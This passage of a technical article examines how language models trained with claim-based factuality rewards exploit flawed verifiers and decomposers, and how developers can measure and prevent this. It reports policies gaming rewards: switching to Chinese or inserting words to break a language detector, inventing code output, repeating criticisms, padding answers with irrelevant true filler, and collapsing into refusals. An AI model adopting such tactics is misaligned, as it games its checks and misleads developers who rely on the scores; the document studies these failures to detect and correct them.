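Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. Systematically rejecting correct answers had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese. The other inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the program detecting the language.

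Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. Accuracy improved but stopped short of its normal level when the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and it fell almost to zero when the accepted word was "python". In the "python" case, the models began to write Python-like code and invent its output, rather than just inserting the word into their usual answers.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity called conditional advantage:

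C(t) = average of A*(y) over the sampled answers y that contain pattern t

A* is the advantage each answer would have received from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if answers with the pattern tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. Tests with three-token phrases gave four broad outcomes.

| Pattern before training | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
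|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The pattern spreads alongside correct answers, and accuracy levels off | The pattern fades and does little harm |

A developer could also calculate the conditional advantage of phrasings in factual answers. Suppose biographies that pack honours into one long sentence also invent more honours than other biographies for the same prompt. Packing would then have a negative conditional advantage, and rewarding it would also reinforce inventing honours. The results on arithmetic suggest that rewarding a phrasing is most damaging when it has a negative conditional advantage and the policy already uses it often. No study has yet measured this for decomposition.

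Decomposers can also cause both undeserved rejection and undeserved acceptance. Wanner and colleagues found that a claim the decomposer makes up usually lowers the score, so a policy could learn to avoid wording that leads to made-up claims. Omitting a false claim raises the score, so the policy could also learn wording that causes more of these omissions.

Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier initially made fewer mistakes but led to worse results, probably because it steadily pushed the model towards answers that were too high or too low.

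Average error rates for decomposers are hard to interpret because they don't show which phrasings cause the errors. *Baichuan-M3* reports that the small extractor it uses during training recovers 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 lists, but the missing claims could be scattered at random or clustered in constructions that a policy could learn to use.

### Errors that many prompts share

Li, Pandey and Chen studied why some errors that a verifier accepts spread and others disappear. They trained a small model, with about 100,000 parameters, on the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some experiments the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others several problems shared the same one. The verifier's overall error rate was the same in all experiments.

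Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. With GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own accepted error, and rose by 66 points when all 64 problems shared the same error.

Training reinforces a verifier error more when the error is shared across problems, because one set of parameters produces the answers to all of them. Suppose the verifier accepts "37", a wrong answer to every problem, for 6 × 6 but rejects it elsewhere. Training on 6 × 6 makes "37" more likely, but training on the other problems makes it less likely, and part of that decrease carries over to 6 × 6. If the verifier accepts "37" everywhere, training on the other problems doesn't make it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered whether the error was shared.

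Their analysis suggests a rough rule that a wrong answer tends to become more common if the verifier accepts it at a higher rate than the model's overall pass rate. An error that the verifier accepts 80% of the time would tend to spread while the overall pass rate is 60% and recede once the pass rate reaches 90%. The rule does not reliably predict which errors will spread, because it ignores other effects that were about as large in their experiments.

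The direction also depended on the training settings. With a different optimiser, the final share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% across runs with a fully shared error. At the two highest learning rates, even problem-specific errors spread.

The result suggests that general writing habits are a greater danger to claim lists than isolated mistakes. Restating facts can add supported claims in a biography, a medical answer or a history of a bridge, but a sentence about a footballer's honours that confuses the decomposer may have no equivalent in most other answers. This extrapolates from a model that answered only with a two-digit number. A shared error there was one identical string, whereas a writing habit produces different words each time.

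The multiplication experiments also show why counting errors is a poor way to decide which ones to fix. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed an error common to all problems, and the other removed errors specific to individual problems. Removing the common error left the model's accuracy higher than the other repair did, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 points at another.

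### A model that learned to repeat itself

Researchers planted the errors in the experiments on arithmetic and access control. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, came across repetition by accident while trying to build a better reward. They were training a model to compare two answers, explain their strengths and weaknesses, and choose the better one. Part of the reward measured how well the model's arguments matched those in a human-written critique.

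To calculate this part of the reward, another language model counted the main arguments in each critique and looked for matches. This resembles claim-based scoring because in both cases the reward depends on how a model divides text into items and counts them.

The researchers first used recall as the reward, measured as the share of the human's arguments that the trained model also made. The model began to produce too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell. Recall encouraged this because each additional criticism might match one of the human's arguments, and an irrelevant one was not penalised.

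They then used F1, which also takes precision into account. Suppose the human critique contains two arguments. A model critique that lists twelve arguments and matches both has a recall of 1.00 but an F1 of only 0.29. One that lists three and matches one has a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.40, so F1 favours the shorter critique.

This did not solve the problem in long training runs. The model began to repeat the same criticisms, and its answers became extremely long. The reward for matching arguments rose while the reward for choosing the better answer fell.

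Exact repetition should not have helped if the scorer counted each distinct argument once, as the published prompt requires. The scorer may have miscounted, or the original prompt may have been less strict. The long runs also used a second trained model to predict the reward where no human critique was available, and that model may have scored repetition too highly. Wang and colleagues describe the behaviour only briefly and don't report how common it was, so their account isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

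To fix this, they had the scorer check for repeated points before counting anything. If it found any, the critique got zero for matching arguments, however good the rest was.

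## What factuality training runs have shown

Few teams have trained a model to write factual answers with a claim-based reward and published enough to show how its writing changed. The experiments with planted errors instead used arithmetic, access rules and multiplication, and the model that learned to repeat itself was writing critiques. The most useful comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained the same model with five versions of their reward.

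### Training with different terms of the reward

Chen and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7,000 synthetic questions. They had the model write ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the answer to each question with the highest factual precision. They used the remaining 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning, switching the detail term (weight λ) and the judge's term (weight μ) on and off. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

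| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
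| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding only precision raised precision by almost 25 points. The model also made more supported claims than before, so these averages don't show the sparse answers that Chen and colleagues warn about elsewhere in the paper. But the judge preferred the model's answers only 43.5% of the time, which they took as a sign that some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

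With the detail term, precision and the number of supported claims both rose, even though longer answers leave more room for mistakes. The win rate, however, fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements, which were true but less relevant. For example, a policy with almost no information about Joren Halvik can still correctly state that a goalkeeper may handle the ball inside the penalty area.

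The size of the change is puzzling because, with λ at 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only 0.0024 to the reward, about a tenth of what the policy gains by correcting one claim in a list of forty. This advantage might add up over thousands of comparisons. However, the paper gives only one figure for each version of the reward, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

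Adding the judge's term brought the win rate back up to 54.4%, with precision less than two points lower than when precision alone was rewarded. The problem returned when λ rose to 0.1. At that weight, going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds 0.041 to the reward, as much as a 41-percentage-point increase in the chance of a favourable judgement. The policy could therefore lose many judgements and still increase its total reward.

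Answers can also become less helpful without online training. Chen and colleagues trained another model on fixed pairs of answers of similar length, in which the preferred answer had higher precision. This model's precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Because the pairs never changed, the decomposer did not process any new phrasings from this model during training.

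Chen and colleagues' detail term lowered the win rate, but *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports a comparison that seems to show the opposite. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with FActScore as the factuality reward won only 29.6% of comparisons with the original model on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long, detailed answers. Adding a term for the number of claims to the reward raised the win rate to 70.3%.

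The two judges used different criteria, which may explain why they disagreed. Chen and colleagues asked theirs to compare how well the answers followed the instruction, while the other judge ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness. The claim-count term raised recall on LongFact from 0.41 to 0.65 and lowered precision from 0.78 to 0.76. A judge ranking answers partly by comprehensiveness might favor the extra claims even if some were irrelevant. In both papers, though, rewarding precision without a term for detail or relevance led to answers that the judge rated lower.

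### What a second decomposer can rule out

Chen and colleagues split answers into claims with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct during training but with VeriScore's own fine-tuned extractor for the benchmarks. If the policy had found a sentence pattern that only the Llama decomposer failed to split, using it would have raised the training reward but not the benchmark score. Precision on the benchmarks rose by 23 points for the main model, so errors specific to the Llama decomposer can't explain the rise.

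The second decomposer is a much weaker check on mistakes that both decomposers make. Both are designed to list claims that are verifiable in VeriScore's sense, and both process an answer sentence by sentence. A restated birth year could therefore count twice in training and twice in the test, and a sentence vague enough to yield no claims from one decomposer might yield none from the other. Comparing both decomposers' scores for the same answers, before and after training, would show whether the policy had learned to exploit one in particular, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

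A policy might also learn different habits with a different decomposer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* trained its decomposer on about 10,000 examples that a larger model produced with the Claimify method. Claimify discards sentences it classifies as ambiguous, so a policy trained with this decomposer might gain more reward by writing ambiguous sentences than by repeating claims.

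### Five methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' method and four others, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. Two of the four, FLAME and FactAlign, also score claims from long answers. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, reward short answers and give credit for declining to answer, although KnowRL also scores the facts in the model's reasoning.

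They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and scored the answers with VeriScore. A language model also labelled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant claims "filler". The filler counts in the table are the average number of supported claims minus the average number that were both supported and relevant.

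| Method | Claims per biography | Supported | Filler | Precision | Filler per general answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 0.351 | 4.0 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 0.338 | 3.7 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 1.3 | 0.343 | 3.7 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 0.281 | 3.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 0.342 | 4.4 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.374 | 0.0 |

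No method clearly improved on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote about three words per person. The only other significant gain came from Chen and colleagues' method, which raised F1@K on biographies by 0.017 after the relevance filter. That gain was not significant when K was 23 instead of 20.

The result also depends on the evidence used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, Chen and colleagues' method scored significantly higher than the untrained model. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

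#### An answer about garden designers

Amatya and colleagues also plotted Chen and colleagues' reward against the number of filler claims in each biography, and found that answers with more filler tended to earn higher rewards. In the most striking example, the model was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It wrote that it wasn't sure it knew of him and offered general information instead, such as that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. It also named some well-known designers, and ended by apologising that it had no information about Suarez.

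This answer scored 0.93 on the factuality term, S/(T + 1). A score that high requires at least 13 claims, nearly all of them supported. If the model had stopped after admitting that it didn't know about Suarez, without adding the padding, the decomposer would probably have found no claims, and the term would have been 0.

The model made similar substitutions in other answers. It described the Shaolin Temple when asked about a humorist called Shaolin, and the answer scored 0.84. Its answer to a question about Rangi Te Kanawa moved on to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

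All these answers came from a first run, for which Amatya and colleagues left the judge's term out of the reward. They repeated the training with the full reward and found little difference. The judge's term can add at most 0.1, so the answer about garden designers would still outscore the original Halvik biography, which would get 0.645 with a favourable judgement.

#### Whether training produced the filler

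These examples show that the reward favours filler, but not that training made filler more common. In the table, the model trained with the reward of Chen and colleagues has slightly less filler per biography than the untrained model and slightly more per general answer. Amatya and colleagues report that 36% of its biographies contained filler, which is at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for the methods that answer at length.

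The true amount of filler is probably lower in every row, because the language model may have labeled some relevant claims "irrelevant." When both human annotators gave a claim the same relevance label, they confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

The training was also too brief to be a good test of reward hacking. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small adapter (a set of added weights) instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9. The policy therefore had little chance to learn an exploit.

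Most of the observed changes came before reinforcement learning. After the supervised stage, the model already made 10.3 supported claims per biography with a precision of 0.353, compared with 10.1 and 0.342 after reinforcement learning. But the supervised stage also depended on the decomposer, because Chen and colleagues had used VeriScore to select its training answers. Any phrasing that helped an answer get selected would have entered the training data.

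Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure variation between runs, and their results are weak evidence against the large gains that Chen and colleagues reported with full training. For the same reason, the best evidence that training increases filler is still the original comparison of rewards, where the win rate fell as the number of supported claims rose. That evidence is incomplete because Chen and colleagues describe the general statements they found but don't count them.

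### Changes in the number of claims

In other runs, the number of claims changed in different directions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* trained two models with an all-or-nothing factuality reward and penalties for poor formatting and low information density. Multiplying its average claim counts by the share of correct claims gives the following figures for correct claims.

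| Model and benchmark | True claims per answer, before and after | False claims per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8, 6.1 | 11.8, 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3, 14.3 | 2.3, 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8, 3.1 | 15.9, 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7, 14.5 | 3.6, 1.4 |

On LongFact, both models dropped five or six true claims per answer to remove about two false ones. An all-or-nothing reward favors this trade because omitting a true claim doesn't lower the factuality reward. By the researchers' reading, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography questions, so at least part of the fall in claims came from what the models wrote rather than from sentences the decomposer missed. However, the paper's main accuracy measure counts any answer with zero claims as correct, so it doesn't distinguish an honest refusal from an evasive paragraph from which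 no claims were extracted.

*Features as Rewards (2026)*, which computes its reward from a model's internal activations, checked whether the policy had reduced its hallucinations simply by claiming less. The untrained model averaged 63.6 falsifiable claims per answer and the trained one 63.4, so it had not. However, the count would also stay the same if a policy replaced ten doubtful claims with ten restatements of safe ones.

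The FactAlign retraining described earlier raised gemma-2b's claim density while reducing verbatim repetition, so repeated sentences don't explain the increase. Amatya and colleagues also report that the average answer shrank from 705 words to 593. The published counts are not enough to tell whether the model packed more information into each sentence or wrote more phrases that the decomposer split into overlapping claims, as in the biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers.

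Whatever the cause, the denser claims didn't help. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. Amatya and colleagues had also left out some of the general training data used in the original method. By contrast, FactAlign's released checkpoint, which starts from a larger model, gave answers with about as many claims as those of its starting model (45 compared with 46), but supported claims rose by 6% and unsupported ones fell by 19%. An improvement in accuracy would produce this pattern, but a change in phrasing could too.

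One training run outside factual question answering did change a model's style. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* studies models that describe a network's internal activity in words. Penalising false claims throughout training reduced them, but apparently by making the descriptions vaguer and more hedged. Claimify tends to drop hedged sentences, and other decomposers may weaken them. The result suggests that a policy can learn this style from a reward that penalises false claims, but it doesn't show that a decomposer's mistakes would teach the same style.

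### A missing tag in KnowRL

An error before decomposition can shorten the list of claims as much as a bad decomposer can. KnowRL's factuality term uses FActScore to check the facts in the model's written reasoning. Amatya and colleagues found that the released code removed the tag marking the start of the reasoning before passing the text on. The average number of extracted facts fell from 11.8 to 5.3 per response, and two fifths of the responses yielded none.

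The policy did not cause this fault, which is hard to detect from the reward alone because a score computed from five facts looks much like one computed from twelve. Counting the extracted facts exposes it easily, especially when combined with a count of the responses that yield none.

The fault coincided with a more visible failure, in which the model began refusing almost every question. It would be natural to blame the missing facts, but repairing the tag did not stop the refusals. The reward for correctness makes refusal attractive by itself. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the model has probability p of being right, attempting an answer has an expected reward of

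2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which beats refusing only when p is above two thirds. Few of the model's answers to hard questions would reach that level. Even so, one run avoided the collapse and refused only about 0.2% of the time. It used the learning rate from the paper, which is ten times lower than the one in the released code, and began with the supervised stage that the paper recommends. The same reward can thus lead to very different behaviour under different training settings, so a single collapsed run says little about which part of the reward caused it.

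### Faults in counting and errors in decomposition

These runs provide good evidence that claim-based rewards can favour bad answers, but most of that evidence doesn't concern decomposition errors. If a decomposition error were responsible, the undeserved reward would disappear once the list of claims was corrected.

For the answer about garden designers, the fault is in the formula, which counts every supported claim whether or not it answers the question. The decomposition error is zero. The answer states that garden designers consider the soil, so an error-free decomposer would list that claim and a correct verifier would accept it.

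| Observation | Would an error-free decomposer fix it? |
|---|---|
| General facts about garden designers earn credit | No, because the answer states them and they are true |
| The policy refuses or writes shorter answers | No, because the list correctly reflects the answer |
| "A community leader" and "an community leader" both count | Yes, because the list should contain one claim |
| A bare song title counts as a supported claim | Yes, because a title asserts nothing |
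| KnowRL's code removes a tag before extraction | No, because the decomposer receives damaged input |

The distinction affects which fix will work. A better decomposer would split the garden-designer answer into claims more reliably, but the irrelevant facts would remain. A relevance filter would remove those facts but keep both claims about Beavers, since each is relevant to her biography.

*Think Through Uncertainty (2026)* shows how counting can go wrong even with no separate decomposer. Its policy writes its answer as a list of claims, so nothing has to split the text afterwards. If the answer meets certain conditions, the reward is

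S − ε·T,

where ε is a small cost per claim. The paper includes this cost because the policy could otherwise raise its reward by producing a great many claims, including doubtful ones. A claim with probability p of being true adds p − ε on average, so the cost discourages claims that are very likely to be false. A trivial or off-topic claim that is certainly true still adds 1 − ε, unless one of the other conditions excludes it.

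Near-duplicate claims are the clearest decomposition errors in these trained models' answers, and they raise the score. But nobody counted them before and after training in any of the runs described here, or apparently in any other run published in 2026. Amatya and colleagues give the claims about Beavers as an example but don't report how common such pairs are in each model's answers. They also found that VeriScore often returns a different list of claims for the same answer, so an apparent trend in counts from a single extraction could be noise.

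It is also unclear whether the policy benefited from errors in decomposition in the runs of Chen and colleagues. With the larger weight on detail, the average number of supported claims rose from 23.5 in the untrained model to 44.2. Some of the roughly twenty extra claims may be new facts about the subject, some are probably general statements, and some may repeat a fact already listed. Only the repeats would be evidence that the policy had benefited from these errors, and nobody has published how many there are.

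## Testing and improving a decomposer used in a reward

A developer can measure how much of a rise in reward comes from decomposition errors by scoring the same answers with different claim lists and different verdicts. Other tests can reveal weaknesses before training starts, and several groups have tried to build decomposers that make fewer errors.

### Crossing claim lists with verdicts

For a sample of answers, annotators write a reference list of claims. The annotators and the verifier each judge every claim on both that list and the decomposer's list, so the developer can compute the reward for all four combinations of list and judge. The invented figures below show average precision on the same prompts before and after training.

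| Claim list | Verdicts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Human | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reference | Automatic | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Automatic | Human | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Automatic | Automatic | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The score from the automatic pipeline rose by 0.16, but the answers became only 0.04 more accurate. The two-part identity splits the remaining 0.12 into decomposition error and verifier error. Scoring the automatic list with human verdicts overstated accuracy by 0.02 before training and 0.09 afterwards, so decomposition error contributed 0.07. The verifier's error on the automatic list went from −0.02 to +0.03, which contributed the other 0.05.

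The reference list with automatic verdicts helps explain that last 0.05. The verifier was 0.03 too strict on reference claims both times, so it had not become more lenient in general. It became lenient only on the claims the decomposer now extracts, perhaps because more of them combine a true part with a false one. A developer who looked only at the growing verification error might replace the verifier when the problem was the claim lists.

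Reference lists are expensive, and annotators don't always agree on them. In the human evaluation for *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, three annotators judged claim lists from 25 answers. All three agreed 93% of the time on whether a list repeated a fact (Fleiss' kappa 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only 81% of the time on whether it was complete (kappa 0.5). Omissions are therefore harder to measure than repeats. Having a second annotator write lists for some of the answers would show how much precision depends on who wrote the list.

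The sample also has to be large enough to detect a change in the decomposition error. If that error had a standard deviation of 0.15 across answers, comparing 100 answers from before training with 100 from after would estimate the change with a standard error of about 0.02. The invented change of 0.07 would be easy to distinguish from sampling noise, but a change of 0.02 would not.

### Rewriting the same propositions

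Another test requires fewer resources, and the developer can run it before training. It needs no reference list because the developer decides in advance what each text asserts and which parts are true. The developer writes four versions of the ten Halvik propositions: one in plain sentences, one with repetition, one with the falsehoods in a single compound sentence, and one with the falsehoods in vague sentences. The vague version must still assert all ten, so it can't use "He may have written a memoir", which is a weaker statement than the original.

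The developer also needs a more accurate set of texts to compare with these. A second set could describe a Halvik who did captain Norway, so that seven of the ten propositions are true. The table shows the precision each text would get if every verdict were correct and the decomposer listed four restated truths twice, left the compound sentence whole and dropped the vague sentences.

| | Plain | Repetitive | Compound | Vague |
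|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven true propositions | 0.700 | 0.786 | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| Six true propositions | 0.600 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 1.000 |

The four scores in each row should be equal, but wording alone changes them by up to 0.40. The selection error comes from comparing each text in the top row with each text in the bottom row. When the two texts share a style, the decomposer ranks three pairs correctly and ties on the fourth, for a selection error of 0.125. The plain-text pair is one of the three, so a test on plain text alone would have found no errors. When the styles differ, the decomposer scores the worse text higher in 6 of 12 pairs, no better than chance.

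The developer should also apply each style to the true propositions and to all ten at once. If a decomposer drops every vague sentence, a policy could raise its reward by being vague only about the propositions most likely to be false. This problem may not show up in text that is vague throughout, because the decomposer then drops true and false propositions alike.

This test follows the one that Arunkumar and colleagues ran on their scorers before training. Their test was most useful for the scorer that used Claude Haiku to extract the features. At the start of training, this scorer gave the model's explanations an average of 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. But a scorer that gives scores that are too high can still rank explanations correctly, and this one's selection error was only 0.090. On the test texts, it scored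 slightly too low on average. The model did not learn to exploit it, as the low selection error had suggested.

The developer should score each text several times, since decomposers can return a different list on each run. If a decomposer had a 15% chance of an error on each of ten propositions, about 80% of its lists would contain at least one error. Averaging over repeated runs separates this random variation from the effect of style.

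The test can reveal only the weaknesses that the developer thinks to check for. The developer could look for others by having the policy write fifty versions of the same ten propositions and reading the highest-scoring ones. No published study appears to have run the full test on a factuality decomposer, although Jiang and colleagues came close to doing so for repetition with their padded biographies.

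### Signs to track during training

Once training begins, a few counts on a fixed set of prompts can show whether the policy's style is changing in a suspicious way.

| Sign | Possible exploit | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More claims per 100 words | Restated facts, or phrases that split into overlapping claims | Denser information |
| More claims, but no more distinct claims once entailed ones are removed | Repetition | A useful summary at the end |
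| More sentences that yield no claims | Vague wording that the decomposer drops | More advice or admitted uncertainty |
| A smaller gain in score under a decomposer not used in training | Wording that suits the training decomposer | The other decomposer misses real improvements |

The signs are more informative together. If the average answer stays at 300 words while its list grows from 30 claims to 45, claims per 100 words rise from 10 to 15, which could be good or bad. Most of the extra claims would be new information if the number of distinct claims rose from 27 to 41, but almost all would be repeats if it rose only to 28.

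Such counts can give an early warning. In the original runs by Arunkumar and colleagues, the number of cited features in the two padded runs went outside the range of the other runs within the first third of training.

A combined score such as F1 can hide the same problem. When the researchers tested their models on real access policies, one of the padded models cited nearly every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its F1 was 0.779, higher than the 0.740 and 0.745 of the models trained with the exact scorer, although the differences were within the margin of error. A developer should therefore track S and T separately as well as the combined score.

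The second decomposer should work differently from the first. If the first processes one sentence at a time, one that reads the whole answer at once would be a good check. Its scores may be consistently higher or lower than the first's, so the developer should compare how much each score changes during training.

These signs are useful partly because the policy is not rewarded for keeping them normal. If the developer added claims per 100 words to the reward, training would favour answers with a normal density of claims, and that measure would no longer be very informative.

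### Decomposers trained for quality

A developer who finds a weakness can try to improve the decomposer, and reinforcement learning is one way to do it. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, rewards a decomposer for the sum of three scores. Completeness is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the claims together support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the text supports. Semantic entropy measures variety. It groups claims that entail one another and computes

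entropy = −Σ P(C)·log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C.

Entropy falls when a list repeats one fact many times, but not when it repeats every fact equally often. A list of ten different claims has an entropy of 2.30 with natural logarithms, and so does a list that contains each of those claims twice. Any reward that counts supported claims would be higher for the second list.

Adding the scores also lets a gain in one offset a loss in another. If a decomposer added ten different made-up claims to ten faithful ones, correctness would fall from 1 to 0.5, but entropy would rise from 2.30 to 3.00. With equal weights, as in Huang's experiments, the total would rise by 0.19.

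The trained models did not do this. The largest, with 780 million parameters, reached 93.7% completeness and 99.0% correctness, compared with 95.7% and 94.8% for the much larger Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning contributed little, because the model had already reached 93.7% and 98.9% after supervised training. Only entropy clearly rose, from 0.253 to 0.282. The better scores did not improve fact-checking. All seven verifiers that Huang tested were less accurate with the model's claims than with undivided text, and the best one's balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.4%.

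In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) train a model to check a statement by asking and answering questions about it. They score each question's quality by multiplying three ratings, which measure whether the evidence can answer the question, whether it asks about only one thing, and whether the answer is right. Multiplying the ratings makes it harder for a high one to make up for a low one, and a question that the evidence can't answer scores zero.

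They also test whether each question is necessary by removing its answer and seeing whether a judge still reaches the right verdict. Asking the judge to rate each question's relevance had produced ratings of about 0.9 for almost every question. The removal test suits systems that give one verdict on a whole text, but not those that compute a precision score. The Halvik biography contains four falsehoods, so it would still be unsupported if a decomposer dropped any one of them, and the test would count each as redundant.

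#### Rewarding agreement with a verifier

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains an 8-billion-parameter decomposer on examples from a much larger model, then with GRPO. The reward gives equal weight to correct formatting, the verifier's success on the original sentence and the quality checklist described earlier. The decomposer's macro-F1 averaged 71.8 across six test settings, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's prompt on the same base model and 65.5 for FActScore's. Its lists averaged about 8 claims, similar to VeriScore's and far fewer than FActScore's 23. Other decomposers had higher macro-F1 on the two datasets of whole chatbot answers, which most resemble a policy's output.

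The paper's annotators rated whether each list was complete and free of repeats, and the trained decomposer did well on both. But the training reward doesn't directly measure either quality. The checklist doesn't account for omissions, and a repeated claim can get full marks because the judge is prompted not to compare claims.

The verifier's part of the reward discourages some omissions. If a sentence contains one falsehood and the decomposer drops it, the verifier will probably accept what is left, and the reward will fall because the sentence's label is "not supported". However, dropping a true claim can raise the reward. The reward is 1 − (p − label)², where p is the geometric mean of the verifier's confidence in the claims and the label is 1 for a supported sentence. If a supported sentence has three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is 0.93. If the decomposer drops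 the last claim, the reward rises to 0.99. A decomposer could therefore learn to leave out true details that are hard to verify.

The decomposer also works better with some verifiers than with others. When the researchers replaced the verifier used in training with another, macro-F1 on Copilot answers fell from 59 to 19. The untrained base model also scored only 25 with the new verifier, so the trained decomposer was not the only problem. A developer who changes the verifier should still repeat the crossed test.

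#### Checking and repairing a finished list

*CREDENCE* checks and repairs the output of an existing decomposer. A grammar parser looks for claims with several clauses, a second check looks for names, dates and numbers missing from the list of claims, and a third looks for claims with nearly the same meaning. Simple rules then split compound claims, add missing names and remove duplicates. If problems remain, the decomposer can revise its list once.

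The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, before and after the full set of repairs.

| Text | Compound claims | Names, dates and numbers kept | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media style, 100 examples | 8.7%, 2.2% | 96.8%, 99.9% | 4.2%, 0.4% |
| Wikipedia, 1,000 examples | 6.6%, 5.3% | 99.7%, 99.9% | 0.6%, 0.2% |
| News, 1,000 examples | 7.4%, 5.1% | 83.3%, 88.4% | 2.1%, 2.0% |

The social media examples were the only ones in which the repairs removed most compound claims. But the researchers built that dataset with the same conjunction-splitting rules they used in the repairs, so the smaller gains on Wikipedia and news text are better evidence of how well the repairs work.

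These checks would also miss some of the errors in the Halvik biography. Its last sentence reads "He coached in Denmark and wrote a memoir." If the decomposer listed only the coaching, the checks would not flag the omission of the false memoir claim, because the list would still include the sentence's only named place and the single claim would be neither compound nor repeated. The parser also ignores lists of nouns by design, so it would accept "Halvik won two league titles and a player-of-the-year award" as one claim.

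None of this work tested a decomposer on text from a policy that had trained against it. Huang used Wikipedia summaries and existing datasets of claims, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* used ordinary chatbot answers, and *CREDENCE* used benchmark sentences. Each improved its decomposer on fixed text, but in factuality training the policy's text changes while the decomposer stays the same. To test a new decomposer on such text, a developer could briefly train a policy against it, collect the policy's highest-scoring answers and have annotators write reference lists for them. The developer could also train the next version of the decomposer on those lists.

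### When the policy writes its own claim list

A developer can also remove the separate decomposer. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, the policy reasons about a question and then writes a numbered list of claims, each with a confidence score. Another prompt turns the claims with high enough confidence into the final answer. The policy has to list a claim before it can enter the answer, so there is no decomposer that could miss a falsehood inside a long sentence.

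With a penalty of 0.6 for every claim, each supported claim adds a net 0.4 to the reward and each unsupported one subtracts 0.6. The table applies these values to the Halvik propositions, assuming the verdicts are correct and the list passes the other checks.

| Claim list | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ten separate claims, six of them true | 0.0 |
| The four falsehoods left out | 2.4 |
| The four falsehoods packed into one claim | 1.8 |
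| Four true claims listed twice | 1.6 |
| The four falsehoods left out and all six true claims listed twice | 4.8 |

The policy gets a higher reward for leaving out falsehoods than for packing them together. This is an advantage over scoring finished text, where a falsehood can be missing from the claim list but still reach the reader. However, the policy can still increase its reward without limit through repetition.

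The other checks don't fix this problem. A small language model judges whether the answer is relevant, whether the claims are verifiable and whether they match the policy's reasoning. If any score is 0.7 or lower, the whole answer gets a reward of −1. A repeated claim can pass all three checks if the reasoning repeats it too. The verifiability score is the share of claims that pass, so an answer can avoid the penalty even if nearly 30% of its claims fail. The model judges relevance once for the whole answer, so an answer with some filler can still pass. No check requires a claim to contain only one proposition.

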